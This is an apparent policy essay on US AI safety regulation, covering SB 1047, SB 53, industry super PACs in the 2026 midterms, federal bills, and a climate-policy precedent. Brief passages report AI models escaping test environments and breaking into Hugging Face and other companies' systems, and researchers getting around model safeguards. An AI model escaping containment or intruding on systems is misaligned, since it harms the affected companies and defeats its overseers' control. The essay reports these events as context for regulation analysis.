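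Some of these proposals look worse in hindsight. Companies released far larger models than Llama 2 without the catastrophe the limits were meant to prevent, so critics had reason to doubt the next proposed limit. However, SB 1047's threshold was a thousand times higher than the Center's earlier one. Weiss-Blatt shows that some advocates made extreme demands and that a backlash followed, but does not examine what would have happened if they had kept quiet. A broad movement cannot stop its most radical members from publishing proposals, and opponents will quote those proposals whatever the bill contains.

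Ball made a more sympathetic criticism the day after the veto, in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*. Ball argued that SB 1047 combined so many policies that public debate covered only liability, while the duty on data centres to check their customers went almost unexamined. Ball suggested splitting the bill into smaller parts, such as audits, whistleblower protection or transparency, and predicted that serious work on any of them would produce something sensible. Ball also warned safety advocates against allying with unions and campaigners against misinformation, because this would turn their cause into "just another generic left-wing cause".

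Ball, who gave this advice, later spent five months in Trump's White House as the main staff writer of its AI Action Plan, according to 80,000 Hours.

Alexander answered that advocates had already compromised by weakening the bill repeatedly, and that the large companies had ignored the concessions and kept predicting ruin. Alexander asked Ball to name opponents who would accept a slightly weaker version, and quoted a socialist saying, "That already was the compromise". Alexander saw no reason to turn down help from the left if Ball's side had nothing to offer.

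The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published a third criticism. In *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047*, Bailey (2024) argued that the bill ignored the harm of delaying AI, including the loss of lives that faster drug discovery might save. Bailey compared its liability rules to punishing carmakers for accidents. But the law requires carmakers to take reasonable care in designing cars, and Kohler and Klaus point out that the same long-standing duty already applied to AI developers. They thought SB 1047 mostly clarified how to meet that duty and gave the state more power to enforce it.

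### Leicht's explanation of how overreach does damage

In a December 2024 retrospective, Leicht explains more precisely how demands made too early could hurt later ones. Leicht thought the risks were real, so the argument is about timing.

Warnings about biological weapons are the main example. Policy organisations usually said that any particular disaster was unlikely but worth preventing. After a short meeting or a news report, officials remembered the disaster but not that it was unlikely, and some came to see AI-assisted pathogens as a much more urgent danger than the evidence justified. When tests then found that current models gave little help in making such weapons, advocates who had relied on this danger lost credibility. By 2025 Anthropic was tightening its safeguards over the same concern, so the warnings may have been early rather than wrong, but officials can't tell which until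 the danger arrives.

A second problem is that rules against future dangers burden companies with paperwork immediately, while their benefit is preventing a catastrophe years later. Nobody's life visibly improves in the meantime, so such rules are easy to attack when voters and politicians are tired of bureaucracy.

Alliances also hurt the advocates' cause. In Europe, advocates mainly wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models, but to save the whole act they had to side with a broad coalition whose other demands were unpopular with industry and the right. In California, opponents of SB 1047 could portray the advocates' ally SAG-AFTRA as a union protecting its members' jobs. Leicht admitted that this example was less clear, because the bill also had sincere supporters across the political spectrum. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, said on a Lawfare podcast that the bill "became a litmus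 test".

Leicht expected the opponents to be stronger the next time because they now knew one another and had rehearsed their arguments.

The case for patience assumes that advocates would get another chance, which is why Leicht exempted those who saw 2023 as their only one. It also assumes that AI will become dangerous gradually, so that smaller harms alert politicians before the largest ones arrive. Leicht acknowledged that some serious scholars expect sudden jumps instead, and that the case is weaker if they are right.

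### Why companies turned against regulation

AI companies had reasons to oppose binding rules whatever advocates did. In 2023 they could call for regulation with little risk, since Congress had no bill close to passing. The AI Now Institute treats their enthusiasm as superficial and notes that it disappeared when California tried to impose basic documentation and review on a narrow class of models. Supporters of that bill, SB 1047, argued that most developers had already promised much of what it required, in voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. The bill mainly added enforcement. If companies objected to enforcement, a more modest proposal would have reduced their opposition only if it left enforcement out.

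AI companies' later behaviour suggests that the content of a bill mattered too. Anthropic moved towards supporting SB 1047 as legislators changed it. In 2026 OpenAI supported binding California laws on child safety and AI auditors. Some of the opposition was therefore negotiable, though the August amendments to SB 1047 did not win over Google, Meta or OpenAI.

Leading the Future, the industry's largest political network, also fits the overreach argument only in part. It is a group of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025, eleven months after the veto but only weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws. Its central demand was a single national rulebook overriding state laws, which the industry had just failed to get from Congress. Most of those laws had nothing to do with catastrophic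 risk, so companies would have had a motive to organise even if SB 1047 had never existed.

AI investors also had a model to copy. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the cryptocurrency network Fairshake raised a huge fund for the 2024 elections, rewarded allies in both parties and punished candidates who wanted stricter rules. The investors might have imitated Fairshake whether or not advocates overreached.

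The network's choice of target is better evidence for the critics. It spent the most against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier-safety law. If the industry had been worried only about a patchwork of state rules, it could have targeted a sponsor of a law on hiring bias or chatbots instead. Frontier-safety bills probably made the opposition angrier and more focused, but the growth of state AI law and the money at stake are enough to explain why it formed.

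### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new bill kept the disclosure provisions of SB 1047 and dropped most of the others.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties on developers earning over $500 million a year |
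| Safety plan | Written before training, published with redactions | Published, and the developer must follow it |
| Release of dangerous models | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general | To the state's emergency services office |
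| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |

New York similarly narrowed its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after legislators agreed to remove that ban and bring the text close to SB 53.

The defeat of SB 1047 seems to have prepared the way for SB 53. When Newsom vetoed the first bill, he asked a group of researchers led by Li, one of the bill's best-known critics, to propose guardrails for future legislation (Fortune, 2024). The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and SB 53 drew on it. Newsom had also publicly promised safety protocols, which would have made a second veto awkward. Soon after the first veto, Ball had called transparency about safety plans a good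 idea, so at least one prominent critic of SB 1047 already accepted the core of SB 53.

The later law, SB 53, was still much weaker than SB 1047. Whether the fight over SB 1047 caused this depends on what Newsom would have signed in 2024 if advocates had begun with something like SB 53. He might well have signed it, in which case overreach delayed California's law by about a year. But SB 53 may have looked moderate only because people remembered SB 1047, and without that comparison the industry might have fought it just as hard.

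New York is a useful check because its legislators had not already lost a similar fight. Its governor removed the same kind of release ban that SB 1047 had contained. This suggests that Democratic governors of states with large technology or financial industries would accept disclosure requirements but resist a rule that could keep a product off the market. If so, this resistance existed before SB 1047, and advocates discovered it through that bill.

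Leicht and Alexander both made predictions that can be checked against SB 53. Leicht warned that opponents would be more effective in the next round. In California, this was wrong about whether a bill would pass and partly right about how much it would contain. Alexander predicted a real policy victory in 2025 or soon after, and SB 53 was a modest one. Some supporters of SB 1047 had warned the industry that it would never get such a mild offer again, but SB 53 was milder.

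Dividing the bill into parts, as Ball had advised, also worked fairly well. SB 53 required transparency and protected whistleblowers. In 2026, Illinois legislators passed a bill requiring annual outside audits of frontier developers, and California began to regulate AI auditors. This took two years longer than SB 1047 would have, and still left out the release ban and shutdown requirement.

Those omissions may matter. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions recent assessments that US state laws may be poorly suited to incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. SB 1047's definition of a reportable incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, even if nobody was hurt, as long as the behavior demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

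### The industry committees in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future began with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). A rival network, Public First, formed a few months later to support stronger safeguards, with significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred a related non-profit from spending its millions on elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network. The backlash therefore led to a counter-mobilisation, and both sides had industry money.

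The largest fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge counted slightly less spending on Bores, $21.3 million, which was 42 percent of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

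The industry had therefore punished Bores, the author of a frontier-safety law, but the candidate who beat him did not oppose such laws. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). As the defeated candidate, he had reason to say so, but the committees did become much more cautious afterwards. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

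In the AI super PACs' biggest general election effort, two committees spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost by 51.1 to 46.7 percent to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million left, and that Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

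These losses do not show what voters think of AI safety, since Republicans backed by Public First did badly too. Public First spent $857,426 on Scott Singer in Florida and $960,000 on Rhett Marques in Alabama, and both lost. Democrats won widely that year, so a candidate's party probably mattered more than which AI network paid for the advertisements. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI committees together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, but most of the money in those races came from crypto, including $64 million in Ohio.

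The spending does show some of the partisanship that Leicht feared. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that groups sceptical of AI spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Groups favourable to the industry divided their money more evenly, with $18.5 million for Republicans and $11 million for Democrats. Much of this probably reflects anger over data centres, which the advocates of 2023 had not campaigned about.

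A political committee can also influence policy without winning elections, if legislators avoid bills it opposes for fear of becoming its next target. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White argues that Fairshake's power in Congress rested largely on this fear, and that its power fell once the network won only 10 of 18 competitive races. Leading the Future has even less to frighten legislators with, since its one prominent success was the defeat of Bores, though nobody can count how many safety bills other legislators decided not to write after watching that race.

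## Whether dangerous incidents bring regulation back onto the agenda

If attention to AI comes in waves, a dangerous incident should quickly revive regulation, with lawmakers using proposals that are already prepared and writing rules that go further than the last round. Several such incidents in the United States in 2026 put frontier models back on the federal agenda within weeks. By December, members of Congress had written the strictest bills so far, but Congress had enacted none of them, and almost everything the White House asked of AI companies was voluntary.

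### How a focusing event works

Political scientists call an event that draws attention to a problem a focusing event. Thomas Birkland defined the term precisely in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. In his definition, the event is sudden and fairly rare. It causes harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls mainly on one place or group. Officials and the public learn about it at almost the same time.

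People who benefit from existing policy can usually keep a slow problem quiet or influence how others see it. A sudden disaster gives them no time to do this in advance, and outside groups that want change can present the event as proof that the policy has failed. The policy's defenders then try to limit the political damage, for example by calling the disaster a freak accident.

A disaster can alarm people without making clear what should be done. Birkland found that organised experts with their own proposals made a large difference to whether a disaster led to new policy. Seismologists and engineers used earthquakes to press for programmes they had already worked out, but no equally organised group did the same after hurricanes. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for more than a decade. It passed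 the Oil Pollution Act, which the president signed about 17 months after the spill. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant also drew enormous attention, but supporters and opponents of nuclear power each took it as confirmation of what they already believed.

The AI incidents of 2026 only partly fit Birkland's definition. They were sudden and showed that worse could happen, but the direct victims were mostly technology companies, so there were no injured people or damaged town to demand a law. An AI developer may also know about an incident before anyone else. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the software platform Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups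 complained to Senate leaders that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. If companies can choose when officials hear about an incident, they regain some of the head start that a sudden disaster takes away.

### Shocks and responses by date

The first shock came in April, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) describes a remarkable change among Trump's officials after the announcement. For months they had dismissed national security risks from AI and dealt with the subject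 mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws.

On 5 May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models, as the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported. The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, would check them for cybersecurity and other national security risks before release. Trump's order on voluntary reviews followed on 2 June, and two days later a group of House members released a long draft bill.

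The summer's break-ins were the second shock. During a test in July, OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems and several others. By early September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. That month, industry leaders called for slower development of frontier models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the most outspoken.

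| Date in 2026 | Event or response | Legal effect on AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | None, the company's own decision |
| 5 May | Three companies agree to government tests before release | Voluntary |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on model reviews | Voluntary, with no licensing |
| June | Commerce Department sends Anthropic a letter on export licences | Binding on Anthropic |
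| 16–21 July | Hugging Face and OpenAI disclose a break-in by AI models | – |
| 21–23 July | Members of Congress introduce two frontier bills | None unless enacted |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign an accord | No enforcement |
| Early October | Trump sets up the Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates policy, with nonbinding deadlines |
| 19 November–3 December | Members of Congress publish three stricter proposals | None unless enacted |

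The White House moved much faster than in 2023. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 eleven months after ChatGPT's release, while Trump signed Executive Order 14409 at most nine weeks after the Mythos announcement. Trump's order was also easier to agree on, since developers could ignore it without breaking the law.

The break-in may have sped up the FRONTIER Act, but it did not produce it. Senator Mark Warner introduced a testing bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, and the FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. Legislators can't write a serious bill in two days, so the sponsors must have done most of the work earlier. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on LessWrong, traces the FRONTIER Act to the draft of 4 June and calls the seven weeks between them fast for Congress on any subject. The break-in had a clearer effect in November, when Representative Sara Jacobs justified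 a new bill by pointing to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

Electoral pressure also contributed. In mid-September Trump called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" on social media. Two weeks later, five weeks before the midterms, he invited the companies to a meeting. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. Trump apparently no longer thought he could ignore the subject, though he had not changed his mind about regulation.

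### What the federal government can enforce

The June order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing before release, as Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, explains.

The same month, the Commerce Department used a much stronger tool. By Mills's account, it sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. Such a letter lets the department require one company to get licences without writing a rule for the whole industry. This letter was probably the directive that led Anthropic to take two models offline that month. Mills calls it the first use of US export controls on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. An export rule that Biden issued in January 2025 would have covered some weights too, but Trump's administration withdrew it before companies had to comply.

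The legal basis for other limits on releases is less clear. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, although the June order gave nobody the power to approve customers. A company that depends on export permission and federal contracts has good reason to agree to an informal request. Hashim and colleagues write that a licensing law would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The administration therefore had some of the practical power of a licensing system, but there were no published criteria and companies had no obvious way to appeal.

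Dean Ball, who had criticized SB 1047 and since worked in Trump's White House, warned in June of an overcorrection. His worry is understandable, because officials who had recently dismissed the risks were now deciding which customers could use a model, and a government acting in a hurry can easily block a safe one. Informal control is also a poor safeguard against dangerous models, because a president who can limit a release with a phone call can also lift the limit that way.

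The accord of 29 September, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is weaker still. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, promising internal controls on their models, an independent outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to review the results. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The text acknowledges that turning these steps into law may eventually make sense, but Trump promised the same day never to stifle the technology.

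Much of this repeats 2023, when Biden's White House obtained voluntary commitments to internal and external testing before release, better security, labels on AI-generated content and the sharing of information about risks. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists 15 companies that made them, including every signatory of the 2026 accord except xAI. The accord adds outside auditors and board committees. In both years the companies themselves judged whether they had kept their safety promises, though an auditor with access to internal systems could change that.

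Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes the Force as a body that brings together federal AI work and contacts with industry. A presidential task force can't impose new duties on companies unless Congress has given the president that power, so the Force's December deadlines for hiring auditors are not binding. Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that Trump's order on the term changed no existing law but gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

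### The case for self-regulation

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made the main argument against new laws. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Johnson thought fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He argued that companies that wanted to slow down could do so without government orders, and that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. After the White House meeting, Johnson said that the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI were obsolete because the technology had advanced, and that agreement on legislation remained "elusive". Trump argued that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

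These arguments have some support. The letter to Anthropic shows that existing law can apply to a frontier model. Companies also sometimes choose to hold back models, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April. OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord. And Congress could easily write a detailed technical standard that would be out of date before it took effect.

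Self-regulation works badly, however, when a developer that slows down alone loses customers to one that doesn't, so even executives who want a slower pace may need a rule that binds their competitors. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI did not act on staff concerns about security in the months before the Hugging Face break-in. Criminal law can punish a company after an attack but does not make it test a model beforehand. Johnson's objection to a moratorium also did not apply to the leading House bill, which contained audit and reporting requirements but no moratorium.

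Some Republicans took a middle position. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" and wanted industry to design the rules first, after which Congress could write some of them into law. Josh Hawley was glad that the administration was informally testing models and wanted a statute to make sure the testing continued.

### From the June draft to the December bills

The 269-page draft of 4 June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, came from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Companies that broke its safety rules could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft would also have put existing federal programmes into law, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws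 for 3 years*.

The draft's preemption clause divided people who otherwise wanted regulation. For three years, it would have overridden state laws that specifically regulated how companies develop AI models, but not laws on how people use them. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could still enforce the standards, according to a document from Trahan's office quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake". Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that the clause made it worse than no law at all.

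In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the parts on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. The bill's requirements depended on a developer's size and included independent audits, risk assessments and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It still preempted state law. By December Trahan had revised it to leave stronger state laws in place, but she was still trying to persuade Obernolte to support the new version.

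Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Jacobs, Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy had published an outline of the SAFE AI Act two weeks earlier and followed it with a discussion draft. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and allow the government to block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who evaluates models | Control over developers | State laws |
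|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | A voluntary federal testing programme | Published frameworks, with daily fines for violations | Overrides laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Power to block models, but no binding safety standards | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Licence needed before release | Leaves stronger laws in place |
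| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards and power to block models | Leaves stronger laws in place |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill. Its evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally and again before release. The earlier test would close a gap in rules that cover only released models, since a model can escape from a laboratory before its release. Developers would be liable if their models harmed outsiders through actions nobody intended. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which might amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The Act comes closer than any other bill to the pause that the Future of Life Institute demanded in its 2023 letter.

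Most of the SAFE AI Act's rules would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Trump signed it in January 2027, companies would not have to follow those rules until July 2028. Only the power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost at once.

Senate leaders were negotiating a different bargain. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block certain unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. In return, the bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to concentrate on child safety, which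 is direct evidence that the two causes compete for time in Congress.

### What has become law

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law regulating frontier models. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed only one enacted AI law at the end of 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. The only American statutes on frontier safety were state laws in California, New York and Illinois, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.

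It is too early to call this record a failure by the standard of other disasters. If Congress took as long to pass a law after the July break-in as it did after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the law would arrive in December 2027. But Congress had spent years on oil-spill bills before the accident, while the strictest AI bills were only days old.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Bills that have not passed will expire when the current Congress ends that month, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Maria Cantwell, who opposes preemption if the federal standard is weak, is the senior Democrat on the committee that Cruz now chairs. The new majority can hold hearings and bring bills to a vote, but it can't easily make law alone. A bill normally needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and if Trump vetoed it, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers.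 A law in the next two years still depends on Republicans such as Maloy and Obernolte, or on another incident that changes Trump's mind.

Federal policy went further in 2026 than in 2023 in some respects but not others. Trump's administration kept a company from offering a model, which Biden's never did, but Trump has not replaced Biden's reporting duty. It is impossible to say whether attention now settles at a higher level between shocks, because they came only two or three months apart, too close together to show how far attention would fall in a quiet period.

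### Whether danger or preparation produced the response

One explanation is that the government responded to evidence of danger, regardless of the advocacy in 2023. The sequence of events supports this. Trump's officials had rejected the language of safety and had no loyalty to the people who used it. They changed course after one company announced Mythos, a model that could break into computers, which they saw as a national security problem. Their only clearly binding step relied on export powers that Congress had updated in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. A model like Mythos would probably have alarmed the White House even if advocates had stayed silent in 2023.

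The contents of the bills are harder to explain without earlier work. The June draft defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. California's SB 53 contains the same phrase and both figures, along with the same $500 million revenue threshold and a similar provision on models that evade oversight while a company uses them internally. SB 53 grew out of the fight over SB 1047, which had taken its computing threshold from Biden's order, so the federal draft can be traced back to 2023. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found signs of a wider consensus on published safety frameworks, even though many governments had turned away from the concerns of 2023.

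Reused wording is only modest evidence of influence. Congressional staff could have written another definition of catastrophe in a few days, and senators don't vote for a bill because of its definitions. Reusing the text probably saved time and left less to argue about, since large developers already had to comply with it in California.

The testing centre is better evidence that preparation mattered. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share models with it in August 2024, while Biden was still president. When the Trump administration wanted early access to other companies' models in 2026, it could extend that arrangement and use an office that already had testers. But intelligence agencies could have examined models' hacking ability instead, and a bill by Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give the testing to the Energy Department. Trahan wanted the work done in the Commerce Department,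 where the public could see it, not "buried inside the national security apparatus". Without the 2023 institute, the tests would probably still have happened, but later and more secretly.

Some of the same people were involved too. Hawley and Blumenthal, who had led the 2023 Senate hearing, introduced their testing bill in 2025, before the incidents. Obernolte chaired the House task force whose report Johnson dismissed as obsolete, and then wrote the main House bill. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Schiff describes four years of learning from AI experts and hearing about existential risk. He doubts that everyone in Congress had done the same, which suggests that only a few members had prepared.

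Advocates had their most visible effect on preemption. In June, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The Future of Life Institute and all three groups behind SB 1047, or their sister organisations, also signed its September letter asking Congress to preserve state powers. By December, Trahan's revised bill left stronger state laws in place. The campaign was not the only cause, since many Democrats already disliked preemption and the Senate had rejected a moratorium 99 to 1. But a hacking model gives legislators no reason to prefer state laws to federal ones, so organised groups with a settled position mattered more on that question than the incidents did.

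## The climate policy precedent of 2007 to 2010

In 2007 American climate campaigners had an opportunity much like the one AI safety advocates had in 2023. Scientists' warnings were prominent in the news, senior politicians in both parties accepted that there was a problem, and large companies asked Congress to regulate them. The resulting bill failed in 2010, and Congress passed no major climate law until 2022. Enough time has passed to see what happened to attention and policy afterward, which is not yet possible for AI.

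### How cap-and-trade works

The campaigners' main proposal was cap-and-trade, in which the government caps total emissions and issues permits that add up to the cap. A company must hold a permit for every tonne it emits, and companies can sell each other the permits they don't need.

Suppose two power companies, North and South, each emit 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The government wants to cut the total from 200 tonnes to 160, so it gives each company 80 permits. North can reduce its emissions for $20 a tonne, but South has older plants and would have to spend $60 a tonne. Without trading, each company must cut 20 tonnes, and together they spend

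(20 × $20) + (20 × $60) = $1,600

With trading, North cuts all 40 tonnes for $800 and sells its 20 spare permits to South for, say, $40 each. The $800 from the sale covers North's cost, and South pays $800 instead of $1,200. Emissions fall to 160 tonnes either way, but trading halves the total cost.

The government can also auction the permits, which raises public money but costs the companies more. Under either method, emissions have a price, and power companies usually pass some of that cost on to their customers.

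The European Union has run a carbon market since 2005. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) reports that the market had too many permits at first, the price crashed, and critics said it had failed. The market survived long enough for regulators to tighten the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47 percent. Cheaper wind and solar power also contributed to the fall.

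### How the opening formed and closed

In February 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, reported that warming was unequivocal and largely caused by greenhouse gases. Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* won an Academy Award the same month. In April the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act of 1970, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could regulate them without a new law. The prospect of EPA regulation probably made some companies more interested in legislation, which they could help write.

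Republicans had also backed cap-and-trade. President George H. W. Bush agreed to a similar system in 1990 for sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, and Congress approved it by overwhelming margins. According to Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight*, all three serious candidates for the 2008 Democratic presidential nomination had cap-and-trade plans, as did the Republican nominee, John McCain.

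In June 2008 a cap-and-trade bill won 48 votes in the Senate, and six absent senators, including McCain and Barack Obama, recorded their support, according to Policy Options. The total of 54 was still short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster.

On 26 June 2009 the House passed the American Clean Energy and Security Act by 219 votes to 212. People usually call it Waxman–Markey, after its sponsors Henry Waxman and Ed Markey. Forty-four Democrats voted against the bill, so it would have failed without the eight Republicans who supported it.

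The opposition then organised quickly. That August the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement only six months old, filled Democrats' local meetings with demonstrators. In January 2010 the Republican Scott Brown won a Senate seat in Massachusetts, and the Democrats lost their sixtieth vote. In July Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, gave up on the climate bill without holding a vote.

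### A bargain among insiders and a turn among Republicans

In the best-known account of the failure, *Naming the Problem*, the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) blames both the campaign's reliance on a private bargain and a change in the Republican Party that the bargainers missed.

Large companies and environmental groups struck the bargain in a coalition called the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). Members paid $100,000 a year, and their leaders negotiated how fast emissions should fall and which industries would get free permits. A company could sign the agreement while its trade association lobbied against the bill. The environmental groups had no such fallback, so they kept making concessions. Ordinary people saw advertisements about green jobs but learned little about what the bill would do for them. In May 2009, only 24 percent of respondents to a Rasmussen poll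 said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents had a simpler message: the bill would cost each family up to $3,100 a year.

Skocpol contrasts this with the campaign for Obama's health care law, which Congress passed in March 2010. A coalition called Health Care for America Now had spent years building a network of unions and local groups. After Brown's victory, the network kept pressing House Democrats to pass the law, while nobody could apply similar pressure for the climate bill.

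Skocpol's main evidence on the Republican turn is the score from 0 to 100 that the League of Conservation Voters gives members of Congress each year for their environmental votes. The gap between the parties' averages was 29 points in 1990, 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. Republican and Democratic voters were only 10 to 15 points apart on environmental spending from the mid-1990s to 2006. Republican politicians had therefore moved long before their voters, and before Obama or the Tea Party. McCain, whom USCAP was counting on, began voting like the party's leaders in 2007.

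Skocpol's evidence about Republicans is much better than her evidence about organising. In Time, the journalist Michael Grunwald objected that nothing in her report shows that Health Care for America Now changed a single vote. The health law also depended on private deals, including some with drug companies and insurers. Grunwald thought the real difference was that all 60 Democratic senators could be persuaded to support health reform, whereas several from coal and oil states would never vote for cap-and-trade.

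In Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*, Eric Pooley, who had written a book about the campaign, accused Skocpol of hindsight bias. Pooley argued that USCAP was only one part of the plan and the biggest reason the bill passed the House. Campaigners had also sought alliances with unions, veterans and religious groups, but these stayed weak, and there was no time to build a movement before the political opportunity passed. Pooley had since joined the Environmental Defense Fund, a leading member of USCAP, and so had an interest in defending USCAP. But Pooley agreed that campaigners had no plan for dealing with the Tea Party.

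### Senate rules, the White House and lobbying

Joe Romm of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, thought the climate bill could have passed through reconciliation, a procedure for budget bills that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. He wrote in Grist that Reid had considered using it in March 2009, but that the heads of Duke Energy and the Environmental Defense Fund talked him out of it. The White House kept the option open for health care instead. Romm also blamed Obama for putting health care first and never giving a major national speech on climate change.

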